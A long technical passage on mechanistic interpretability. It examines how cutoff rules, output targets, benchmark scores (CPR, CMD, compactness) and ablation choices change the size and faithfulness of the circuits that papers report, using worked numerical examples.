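Conservation doesn't limit the total score over all layers. When a neuron contributes to the output through a later neuron, both get credit for that contribution. In the small network, A, B and C have scores of 9, 8 and 2, which add up to 19 for an output of 11. If all scores were positive and added up to the output just once, at most 1 / 0.005 = 200 nodes could reach the cutoff. The Dallas circuit has 257 neurons that each account for at least 0.5% of the target, so their scores (or their absolute values, if the code uses those) add up to at least 128.5% of it. The same output can count more times in a deeper model, so the same τ may not be equally strict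 in models of different depth.

### Keeping a share of the total influence

Ameisen and colleagues use a cumulative-influence threshold, which keeps the highest-ranked nodes until together they hold a set share of the total. They apply it to attribution graphs built with transcoders. A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP that expresses its computation through many features, only a few of which are active at any token. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, error terms for whatever the transcoder missed, and several candidate output tokens. Such a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so they prune it as follows:

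1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. For each node, divide the weights of its incoming edges by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Add up the influence along every path. If A is the matrix of normalised weights, A² contains the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along paths of three steps, and so on. The sum of them all is A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, so a single matrix inverse replaces the search through every path.
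4. Calculate each node's influence on the output tokens, weighting each token by its probability.
5. Rank the nodes by influence and keep those that account for 80% of the total.
6. In the smaller graph, multiply each edge's normalised weight by the influence of the node that receives it, and keep the edges that account for 98% of the total.

These defaults typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

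In the three-neuron network, A supplies 75% of B's input and B supplies 73% of the output, so B's influence on the output is 0.73. A's influence is 0.27 directly plus 0.75 · 0.73 = 0.55 through B, for a total of 0.82. C's influence is 0.18. These values equal the attribution scores of B, A and C (8, 9 and 2) divided by the output of 11. The two methods agree here because every contribution is positive.

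A neuron's score relative to the output and its influence differ when contributions cancel. Suppose one neuron adds 6 to the output and another subtracts 5, leaving an output of 1. Relative to the output, their scores are 600% and −500%. Their influences are 55% and 45%, because influence is the absolute value of a neuron's contribution divided by the sum of all the absolute values. A strong inhibitory neuron can therefore join the circuit, but its influence doesn't indicate whether it supports or opposes the answer.

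The 80% is also not a share of the output. The influences in the three-neuron network add up to 1.73 because A and B both get credit for the path they share. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the percentage of influence lost. They tested influence as a basis for ranking by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. This result supports ranking nodes by influence but doesn't justify any particular cutoff.

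Two details in the printed pseudocode matter to anyone who reimplements the method. First, it keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below 80%, so it leaves out the node that would push it above 80%. In the three-neuron network, A has 47% of the total influence and B has 42%, so this rule would keep only A, although in a large graph it leaves out just one node of many. Second, the pseudocode multiplies the influence matrix by the output weights in the wrong order for the matrix's layout. Taken literally, it would calculate how much the output tokens influence the other nodes, which is zero.

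### Other ways to choose where to stop

The 2023 paper *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an older method that uses an absolute threshold. ACDC works backwards from the output, ablating edges one at a time, and discards an edge if removing it worsens the metric by less than a fixed amount. When the metric compares output probabilities, adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the result. But the same threshold can be strict for one metric or task and lenient for another. ACDC also has to run the model for every edge it tries, and each decision depends on the edges it has already removed.

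A fixed top-k rule keeps the k highest-ranked nodes. Arora and colleagues used this rule for the agreement task. It allows a fair comparison between methods, but the circuit's size isn't a finding about the model because the researcher chooses it.

Researchers can also look for the smallest circuit that reaches a set faithfulness, such as the 80% that Tigges and colleagues required. They usually add parts in order of their scores and test each resulting circuit. This finds the smallest circuit along that ranking, which may not be the smallest possible. They also need to test the final circuit on other prompts, because they selected it for its faithfulness on the first ones.

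An invented list of ten scores shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the top five logits add up to 100, so τ = 0.005 gives a cutoff of 0.5. The relative threshold uses the signed scores, as in the printed formula. The other two rules use absolute values, which here stand in for influences in the cumulative rule. That rule includes the node that crosses 80%.

| Node | Score | Running share of total | Relative, τ = 0.005 | Cumulative, 80% | Top 5 |
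|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 40% | in | in | in |
| b | 5 | 60% | in | in | in |
| c | 3 | 72% | in | in | in |
| d | −2.5 | 82% | out | in | in |
| e | 1.5 | 88% | in | out | in |
| f | 1 | 92% | in | out | out |
| g | 0.8 | 95.2% | in | out | out |
| h | 0.55 | 97.4% | in | out | out |
| i | 0.4 | 99% | out | out | out |
| j | −0.25 | 100% | out | out | out |
| **Circuit size** | | | **7** | **4** | **5** |

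The largest circuit doesn't contain the smallest one, because the relative threshold drops d. If the threshold were applied to absolute values, the largest circuit would keep d and have eight nodes. If a constant from outside these nodes raised every logit by 4, the cutoff would be 0.6 and the largest circuit would lose h. The other two circuits would stay the same.

The cumulative rule has a different weakness, which is that the size of the circuit depends on how many weak nodes the graph contains. Suppose the list also contained 100 nodes with a score of 0.1 each. The total would rise from 25 to 35, and the 80% cutoff would rise to 28. The circuit would then need all ten original nodes and 30 of the new ones to reach the cutoff, so it would grow from 4 nodes to 40. The relative and top-5 circuits wouldn't change.

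Some researchers combine a fixed limit on the number of features with a relative cutoff. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how models store and retrieve facts across conversations, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the 4,096 highest-ranked features for each prompt, then prune the graph to 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. If the second step counts only the features that survived the first, its 80% is a share of a total that excludes the weakest features. A reader would then need to know both the feature limit and the percentage to compare the result with another graph cut at 80%.

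Each of these rules still requires a judgement about how much to keep. Researchers can repeat the selection over a range of cutoff values to see how much depends on that judgement. They also have to decide which output the scores should explain.

### Choosing the output to explain

The simplest target is the logit of the token that the model produced. Researchers also use logit differences and sums of several logits. For example, in a model choosing between "Austin" and "Dallas", a hypothetical neuron P raises both logits by 2, while another neuron, Q, raises "Austin" by 1 and lowers "Dallas" by 1. P has the larger effect on the "Austin" logit, but only Q changes the difference between the two logits.

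| Target | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Austin" | 2 | 1 |
| "Austin" minus "Dallas" | 0 | 2 |
| "Austin" plus "Dallas" | 4 | 0 |

Q is the only neuron that affects the choice between the two cities, but it scores zero when the target is their sum. P has no effect on that choice, but it may help the model predict that a city comes next. Scores computed with different targets therefore explain different behaviors, and a circuit selected with one target may fail a test that uses another.

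Arora and colleagues use a logit difference for the agreement task and the sum of the top five logits for the Dallas question. They take the idea of using several logits from Ameisen and colleagues, who weight the output tokens by probability. The plain sum instead gives a lot of weight to unlikely answers. In one of *ADAG*'s runs on the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, "Texas" 1.6%, "The" 0.7%, "Oklahoma" 0.6% and "Dallas" 0.2%. These probabilities determine only the differences between the logits, but if the logit of "Austin" were 25, that of "Dallas" would be about 18.8 and all five would add up to about 105. "Austin" would then make up 24% of the target and "Dallas" 18%, even though the probability of "Austin" is nearly 500 times as high.

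*ADAG* recovers some of the lost detail by recording how much each neuron contributes to each of the five logits. But it does this only for neurons that passed the cutoff on the sum, so it would miss a neuron like Q, whose effects cancel.

Hanna and Ameisen describe a real case where a shared contribution may hide a more specific one. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Some features represented the planned word "accountant" and helped the model choose the right article, but only a small part of the total influence passed through them. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest probably went through features that make both "a" and "an" more likely because the sentence needs an article. Yet setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at producing "an". A cutoff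 based on total influence could therefore drop features that determine which of the two words the model produces.

With the difference between the "an" and "a" logits as the target, equal contributions to both words cancel and the planning features stand out more. A constant added to every logit cancels too. But a logit difference works badly with a relative threshold when the two logits are close. If the difference is 4, τ = 0.005 gives a cutoff of 0.02. If the difference is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.001, and far more nodes may qualify because large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the wrong answer has the higher logit, the difference and the cutoff are both negative, so the rule as printed would keep even some nodes that work against the right answer.

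The target can also include as many output tokens as it takes to cover a set share of the probability. Mao and colleagues use up to five tokens that together cover at least 80%. By default, circuit-tracer, a software library for building attribution graphs, uses up to ten tokens and a 95% threshold, according to its documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. On the Dallas question, both settings would select only "Austin", which has 96.5% of the probability. If a model instead gave its top five tokens 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the first setting would select three tokens and the second all five. This adapts the target to how certain the model is, but circuits found with the same settings may explain different numbers of possible answers for different prompts.

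## How the cutoff changes the reported size

Most ranked lists of attribution scores have a few large values followed by many small ones, and the cutoff usually falls among the small ones. Lowering the cutoff slightly can add a handful of nodes or several hundred, depending on how quickly the scores decline there.

### An illustration with a power law

Suppose the node ranked r has a score of

score(r) = c · r^(−α)

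as a fraction of the output. This is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, not a measured law of language models. Here c is the score of the top node, and α determines how steeply the scores fall. A relative threshold keeps node r if c · r^(−α) ≥ τ. Solving for r gives

number of nodes kept = (c/τ)^(1/α)

If the top node accounts for 5% of the output and the cutoff is 0.5%, then c/τ = 0.05 / 0.005 = 10. The table shows the circuit's size, rounded down, at cutoffs of 0.5% and 0.25%.

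| α | Nodes kept at τ = 0.005 | Nodes kept at τ = 0.0025 | Growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 100 | 400 | 4 times |

At α = 0.5, the 100th node scores 0.500% and the 101st scores 0.498%. A cutoff of 0.5% keeps the first and drops the second, although they contribute almost equally to the output. Halving the cutoff adds 300 nodes, each contributing between 0.25% and 0.5% of the output.

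The formula depends only on the ratio c/τ, so an error in the scale of the scores has the same effect as a different cutoff. An attribution method that doubled every score would also turn the 100-node circuit into one with 400 nodes. Leaving out the half rule for gated MLPs causes this kind of error.

### A sweep of eleven thresholds

Real scores need not follow a power law, so finding out how sensitive a circuit is to its cutoff requires repeating the selection at several cutoffs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this for ACDC, which tries removing one edge at a time. Its copying experiments use five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers tried 11 thresholds from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, each about 2.5 times the next. The threshold applies to KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's and is zero when they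 match.

They then chose one threshold for each model as follows:

1. Discard any threshold if another one gives both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence.
2. Keep those whose circuit retains at least 80% of the model's accuracy, has a divergence below 0.5, and falls within an expected size range for that model.
3. Let a person pick one of the remaining thresholds.

Because of the expected size range, the reported size is partly an assumption of the procedure and not only a result of it.

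At the chosen thresholds, the circuits contained an average of 30.9% of the edges in Pythia-70m and 2.8% in Pythia-1.4b. The researchers conclude that circuits become sparser as models grow, but this is true only of the percentages. Pythia-70m has 1,324 edges in total and Pythia-1.4b has 80,581, so the average circuit grows from about 409 edges in the smaller model to about 2,277 in the larger one.

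The thresholds also differ between models. The paper gives the number of edges at each chosen threshold and at the thresholds on either side, so all five models can be compared at a threshold of 0.00063. These figures come from the circuits used to choose the thresholds, so the percentages differ slightly from the averages above.

| Model | Edges in the graph | Chosen threshold | Edges kept at chosen threshold | Edges kept at 0.00063 |
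|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 436 (32.9%) | 590 (44.6%) |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 1,396 (12.2%) | 1,396 (12.2%) |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 3,444 (4.3%) | 2,073 (2.6%) |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 939 (9.4%) | 1,425 (14.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2,097 (2.6%) | 2,097 (2.6%) |

Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have graphs of the same size. At the thresholds chosen for each model, Pythia-410m's circuit has 64% more edges, but at a common threshold the two circuits differ by only about 1%. The common threshold isn't necessarily fairer, because Pythia-410m's larger circuit also matched its full model more closely, with a divergence of 0.29 against 0.50 for Pythia-1.4b. A reader can't tell how much of the size difference comes from the models unless either the threshold or the match is held constant.

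The three neighbouring thresholds span a factor of 6.3. Over that range, the number of edges changed by a factor of 2.0 in Pythia-70m and 3.1 in Pythia-1.4b, with the other models in between. Halving the threshold would therefore increase the number of edges by roughly 30% to 54%, which corresponds to α between about 2.7 and 1.6. The comparison with the power law is loose because ACDC doesn't apply its threshold to a fixed list of scores.

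Changing the threshold can change a circuit's size by more than the differences a researcher wants to study. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits for the rarest tokens tested had 27% more edges than those for the most common ones, while moving to the next lower threshold made a circuit 80% larger. The researchers used the same threshold for both kinds of token, so the choice of threshold didn't distort their comparison, but different thresholds would distort a comparison between papers. The kind of ablation can change the selected size even more than the threshold does.

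Their main conclusion depended much less on the threshold. They divided a circuit's accuracy on tokens from other frequency ranges by its accuracy on the mix of tokens used to find it. This ratio changed by at most 5.5 percentage points when they moved to a neighbouring threshold. A paper's finding about what a circuit does can therefore be robust even if the circuit's reported size depends heavily on the threshold.

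Anyone reproducing these circuits should also check the pruning formula, which as printed compares the threshold with the circuit's total divergence from the model. The chosen circuits have total divergences at least 150 times their thresholds, so the code presumably compares the threshold with the increase in divergence from removing one edge, as ACDC normally does.

### The same percentage applied to different graphs

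Although cumulative-influence thresholds are percentages, the same threshold can remove most of one graph and much less of another. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces circuits in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, and prunes with the same defaults as Ameisen and colleagues, 80% of the influence for nodes and 98% for edges. These settings reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 in FLUX.1, compared with about 10 in the language-model graphs, and the number of edges by a factor of about 10, compared with about 500.

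The difference may be due largely to steps taken before and during pruning. FLUX.1 processes 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, and one feature can be active at many of them. Graphs that explain an image feature start with a median of 10,356 nodes. Mazur and colleagues merge the copies of each feature at different positions, which usually leaves 900 to 1,000 nodes. They then apply the 80% rule separately to image and text features, and keep every error node. Dividing by 2.4 gives a final size of about 400, so a paper could describe much the same graph as having 10,000, 1,000 or 400 nodes.

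The power law shows roughly how much weak nodes can enlarge a circuit under a cumulative threshold. With α = 1, a circuit that holds 80% of the total needs 224 nodes if the graph has 1,000, and 1,412 if it has 10,000.

Raising the percentage also requires many more nodes, because the added nodes are weak. In the graph with 1,000 nodes, going from 80% to 95% increases the circuit from 224 nodes to 688. Two papers using these two percentages could report circuits that differ in size by a factor of about three, even if their models have identical scores.

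### Agreement at the top and disagreement further down

With a looser cutoff, the choice of attribution method also has more effect on which components are included in the circuit. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1b chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". They ranked the model's MLP neurons twice, once counting effects that pass through other MLPs and once blocking those effects, which left only routes through attention and the running list.

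The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons (84%), but only 356 of their top 1,024 (35%). That is still far more than chance, which would give an overlap of about eight neurons at most for two random sets of 1,024 from this model. However, if one researcher reported the top 1,024 neurons from the first ranking as a circuit and another did the same with the second, the reported sizes would match even though about two thirds of the neurons in each circuit would be missing from the other.

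Some changes to the scoring have little effect on which neurons rank highest. Yao and colleagues compared multiplying the gradient by a neuron's activation with multiplying it by the difference between the neuron's normal and counterfactual activations. Both methods ranked the top 50 neurons in the same order, and their lists of the top 1,024 shared 944 neurons.

They eventually built a much smaller circuit by hand, with 18 neurons and one attention head. All 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 whether or not other MLPs were blocked. A researcher who uses a loose cutoff can check for this problem by measuring the overlap between methods at several circuit sizes, since high overlap among the strongest nodes doesn't guarantee high overlap among the rest.

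### Stopping at a share of the behaviour

Stopping when the circuit recovers a set share of the behaviour ties its size to a result that researchers can test, but the required share is still their choice. Besides the 80% that Tigges and colleagues required, papers use 85% or 90%. A stopping rule also leaves open what the percentage measures:

| Rule | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|
| 80%, 85% or 90% of the logit difference | The model's average preference for the right answer over a wrong one |
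| 80% of accuracy | The number of prompts the model answers correctly |
| 50% necessity and sufficiency | The preference lost through mean ablation, and the preference shifted by counterfactual values |
| 0.80 or 0.95 of cumulative influence | The total of the estimated effects, before any ablation test |

Suppose the full model prefers the right answer to the wrong one by 4 logits on every prompt. A circuit that prefers it by 0.1 logits still picks the right answer of the two every time, so it recovers all of the model's accuracy on that choice but only 2.5% of the logit difference. It would meet a cutoff of 90% of the accuracy but miss a cutoff of 50% of the logit difference.

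Two cutoff rules based on the same logit difference can require different scores. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model and −1 for the fully ablated model. A circuit must reach 3.2 to recover 80% of the raw score, but only 3 to reach 80% on the normalised scale, which runs from the ablated score to the full score. A search using the normalised rule may therefore stop earlier and report a smaller circuit.

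A share of cumulative influence isn't a share of the output, so there is no way to convert it into a faithfulness score.

Faithfulness can also fall as a circuit grows, because some of the added parts may oppose the answer. For example, circuits of 50, 100 and 200 edges might have faithfulness scores of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.91. The smallest circuit that reaches 0.80 has 50 edges, but faithfulness stays above 0.80 only after some size between 100 and 200 edges. A paper needs to state which of these sizes it reports.

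The 50% rule in the table comes from Yao and colleagues, who used it to track the agreement circuit during training. They report the circuit's size as the smallest number of top-ranked neurons at the subject's position that score at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they mean-ablate those neurons. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when they give the neurons their counterfactual values.

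In Pythia-1b, this size fell from 555 neurons at training step 2,000 to 31 at step 143,000, although the model was already good at agreement at step 2,000. These sizes are estimates because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. The 31, for example, comes from tests at 16 and 32 neurons.

They also tried requirements of 30% and 70%. The number of neurons generally declined over training at all three levels, which supports their conclusion that the circuit becomes more concentrated. Late in training, though, the choice of percentage affected whether the count rose or fell, as well as its size. Under the 50% rule, the count for Pythia-1b fell from 41 at step 50,000 to 31 at the final checkpoint, but under the 70% rule it rose again at that checkpoint. They think the final model relies more on neurons near the verb, which this count leaves out.

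### Reading a circuit from a curve

A paper can avoid relying on one cutoff by testing circuits of many sizes and plotting faithfulness against size. Readers can then look up the size needed for a given faithfulness, or the faithfulness reached at a given size. They can also see whether a small change in the cutoff would greatly change the reported size.

Comparisons between methods often need both the accuracy at a fixed number of edges and the number of edges needed to reach a fixed accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares ACDC with a method that ranks edges by integrated gradients. When both methods kept the same number of edges, the gradient-based circuits in the four larger models retained only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, against 79–99% for ACDC. To retain even half of the accuracy in the larger models, the gradient method needed three to five times as many edges, or 14–27%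 of the graph. The paper explains that a list of individually important edges doesn't necessarily form a connected subgraph.

The researchers had made the sizes equal, so comparing sizes alone would have missed the first result. The comparison at half of the accuracy shows the difference as a number of edges.

Yao and colleagues give a similar pair of figures for one model at two stages of training. The size at 50% fell from 555 to 31 neurons. For a fixed size, they started with only the attention heads, added 1,024 neurons from several token positions, and measured how much necessity improved. The best 16 of these neurons provided 12% of the improvement at step 2,000 and 52% at step 143,000. The two measurements cover different sets of neurons, but both indicate that the strongest neurons contributed a larger share of the effect later in training.

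### Two scores for the whole curve

Benchmarks need rankings, and curves are harder to rank than single numbers, so Mueller and colleagues summarise the curve by an area in their benchmark, MIB. They say that papers had used faithfulness both to find parts that help the model give the right answer and to find all parts that affect the answer, including those that push against the right one. They proposed a separate score for each purpose.

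The integrated circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve. The integrated circuit-model distance, or CMD, is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges, and f is its faithfulness. A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. In practice, Mueller and colleagues test ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and join the points with straight lines. The area between two neighbouring sizes is the difference between the sizes multiplied by the average of their scores. Adding up these areas gives each size a fixed weight in the total.

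In a hypothetical example, method A finds small circuits that match the model. Method B needs many more edges, and its larger circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

| Share of edges | Weight | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.80 | 0 |
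| 2% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **CPR** | | **0.990** | **1.136** |
| **CMD** | | **0.009** | **0.344** |

The CPR of method B is the weighted sum of its faithfulness scores: 0.04 · 0.20 + 0.075 · 0.50 + 0.2 · 1.20 + 0.4 · 1.50 + 0.25 · 1.00 = 1.136. CMD uses each score's distance from 1 in place of the score.

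Method B has the better CPR, but method A has the better CMD. Method A is the better choice for someone who wants a small circuit that behaves like the model, because it recovers 80% of the behaviour with 1% of the edges. Method B recovers nothing at that size, and its higher CPR comes from circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges.

### Why large circuits dominate the area

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) identifies both problems that give method B its high CPR. The paper introduces a method of the same name that learns a ranking of a model's parts by training on circuits of randomly chosen sizes.

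The logit difference has no upper limit, so values of f above 1 can offset values below 1. A method that scores 0.5 over one half of the size range and 1.5 over the other half would have a CPR of about 1, the same as a method that matches the model at every size.

On MIB's public leaderboard, Arora, Acharya and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6 for their own method and 1.95 for the next best. If no circuit exceeded the full model, CPR could be at most 0.999, the sum of the weights. A score of 5.6 means many of the circuits exaggerate the model's preference several times over. Their method is trained to maximise the logit difference, which directly rewards this exaggeration.

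The other problem is that CPR gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones researchers hope to find. The ten sizes are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but CPR measures the area on a linear one, so half of the total width lies between 50% and 100% of the edges and only about a tenth lies below 10%.

When edges are ranked at random, circuits with up to half of the edges have a faithfulness of about 0. Faithfulness then rises to 1 at the last circuit, which is the whole model. This final interval contributes 0.5 · (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25 to the CPR, so a method that ranks edges no better than chance still scores about 0.25.

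CMD has some of the same problems. This follows from its formula, not from an experiment. However, CMD measures the distance from 1 separately at each size, so an excess at one size can't cancel a shortfall at another. The method that alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 would have a CMD of about 0.5 and correctly score as a poor match.

Deviations on different prompts can still cancel, because CMD takes the distance from 1 only after faithfulness at each size is averaged over the dataset. If a circuit scores 0.5 on half of the prompts and 1.5 on the rest, its average is 1 and it adds nothing to CMD. CMD also has no upper limit. One circuit with half of the edges and a faithfulness of 3.5 would add 0.4 · 2.5 = 1.0 to the score, which is more than a random ranking's total of about 0.75.

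CMD gives small circuits as little weight as CPR does. If method A's four smallest circuits recovered nothing, its CMD would rise from 0.009 to 0.018 and its CPR would fall from 0.990 to 0.981. The method would no longer have a useful circuit with 1% of the edges, but neither score would change much.

### A score on a logarithmic scale

Arora, Acharya and colleagues propose a score called compactness, which changes both the quantity measured and the scale for size. It replaces faithfulness with interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. This is the share of prompts for which the circuit gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual answer while everything outside the circuit carries counterfactual values. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so exaggerated logit differences earn nothing extra. With k_1 to k_n as the tested sizes,

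compactness = 1 / (log k_n − log k_1) · Σ (log k_(i+1) − log k_i) · (IIA(k_i) + IIA(k_(i+1))) / 2

On the logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 10% of the edges counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. Two thirds of the score comes from circuits with at most 10% of the edges. A random ranking whose accuracy stays at 0 up to half of the edges and then rises to 1 has a compactness of only about 0.05.

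In another invented example, one method gets every prompt right with at least 1% of the edges and none right at the smaller sizes tested. The other method's threshold is 10%. If faithfulness follows the same pattern as accuracy, their CPR scores are close, at 0.99 and 0.93, but their compactness scores are far apart, at 0.72 and 0.38.

The two scores also rank real methods differently. Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that older methods that train a circuit for one fixed size did well on CPR but scored lower on compactness than a ranking by a single gradient. Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR for every type of unit they tested, from whole heads to autoencoder features. On compactness, it was better than integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on the unit. When they chose its training sizes on a logarithmic scale, it beat integrated gradients on compactness but lost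 some CPR. The choice of score therefore affects which circuits a trained method finds, as well as how the method ranks.

Compactness treats a lead of 0.01 logits the same as a lead of 5, so it misses parts that strengthen the right answer without changing which answer wins. The paper acknowledges that logit differences are better at measuring these effects. Compactness also doesn't penalise a circuit that exaggerates the model's preference, so it doesn't replace CMD as a measure of how closely a circuit matches the model.

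The compactness score also depends on the smallest size tested, because a logarithmic scale has no natural starting point. A method that gets every prompt right from 0.1% of the edges upwards has a compactness of 1 on the current grid. If the benchmark added a test at 0.01% and the method failed it completely, the score would fall to 0.875, even though the circuits already tested would be unchanged.

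## Testing whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour

Every point on a faithfulness curve comes from an ablation experiment, and the same circuit can get different scores depending on how that experiment is set up. Miller and colleagues list six choices in the setup: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to ablate the circuit or everything else, and whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a counterfactual one. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

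To see how much this matters, they retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task without changing it. Its published score was 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use counterfactual values instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts for mean ablation | Higher |
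| Test only prompts that name the giver first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The second effect was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Later researchers have confirmed the general finding. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), for instance, reports that varying several choices at once produced many different circuits for the name task.

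### What to put in place of the ablated parts

Miller and colleagues show why the replacement value matters with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its exact algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation deletes that information and breaks the model, so the edge counts as part of the circuit under this method. Counterfactual ablation replaces the edge's value with its value from another prompt. Token positions are the same in both prompts, so the output doesn't change and the edge is left out of the circuit.

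The 2023 paper that introduced ACDC tested three search methods based on counterfactual ablation against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues instead used the counterfactual circuit as the correct answer and made all three methods work with edges, every method recovered it perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation.

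On the name task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for studying how the model decides that a name comes next, and mean ablation for studying how it chooses between two names. A reader of the blog version of their work pointed out that mean ablation would also remove the information that a name should come next if the average were taken over ordinary web text, and they agreed.

The score also depends on how many prompts are averaged. Miller and colleagues reproduced the published 87% with only about four prompts, and larger sets gave higher scores. They suspect that an average over few prompts is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while a smoother average only removes information. Adding prompts takes little compute, since each requires one forward pass.

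In another of their tests, a model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Counterfactual ablation gave 0%, because the replacement values came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that wrong answer. A circuit with 20% accuracy would therefore be worse than the fully ablated model under mean ablation, but better under counterfactual ablation.

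Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue for zero ablation because averages and counterfactual values can still contain traces of the original input. They report that well-known circuits fall to nearly random performance when run alone. Zero ablation is a stricter test, but a circuit may fail it only because its nodes no longer receive their usual constant background input.

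Optimal ablation is a compromise that replaces each ablated part with a constant trained to keep the circuit's output probabilities close to the full model's. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the same circuits with three kinds of ablation in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. The last row is for a small model that completes Python documentation by naming a function's next argument.

| Circuit | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
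|---|---|---|---|
| Names, found by hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Names, ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Names, integrated gradients, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Names, Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Documentation, found by hand, 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |

Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, gives the worst match on the name task under mean ablation and the best under counterfactual ablation. Part of this reversal arises because the researchers chose the sizes of the Edge Pruning and integrated-gradients circuits by their counterfactual scores, which favours both under counterfactual ablation. The hand-made circuit shows the effect of the ablation method more clearly, since its score falls from 0.956 to 0.644 while the circuit stays the same.

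Optimal ablation took about 10,000 training updates per circuit on the name task. The training chooses constants that make the circuit's output resemble the model's, so a high score shows what the circuit can do with the most helpful constants, which may not resemble anything it receives in normal use. Running both mean and counterfactual ablation needs no training, but the two may give different scores.

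### Nodes, edges and parts left running

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating nodes leaves every connection between the retained heads intact, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections too, and kept each head only at its specified positions, the median score rose well above 100%. The extra connections may therefore reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues found this result concerning because this version of the test most closely matches the circuit as described.

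They recommend testing edges with edge ablation, and testing position-specific circuits at the positions they specify. This takes more complicated code, though they released a fast implementation. Ablating whole paths from input to output would be stricter still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

An experimenter can run the normal prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run the counterfactual prompt and restore the circuit's normal values. The second test gives weaker evidence because nodes outside the circuit can receive the restored values and pass them on, so the result may depend partly on nodes the circuit leaves out.

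Some parts of the model may also stay on without counting towards the circuit's size. The 26-head circuit runs with all of the model's MLPs active. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, the size of a circuit in the smallest Pythia model leaves out the embedding and the first layer's features. A fair baseline keeps the same uncounted parts running when measuring m(∅), so that the circuit's score excludes what they do alone. This needs only one more run over the prompts.

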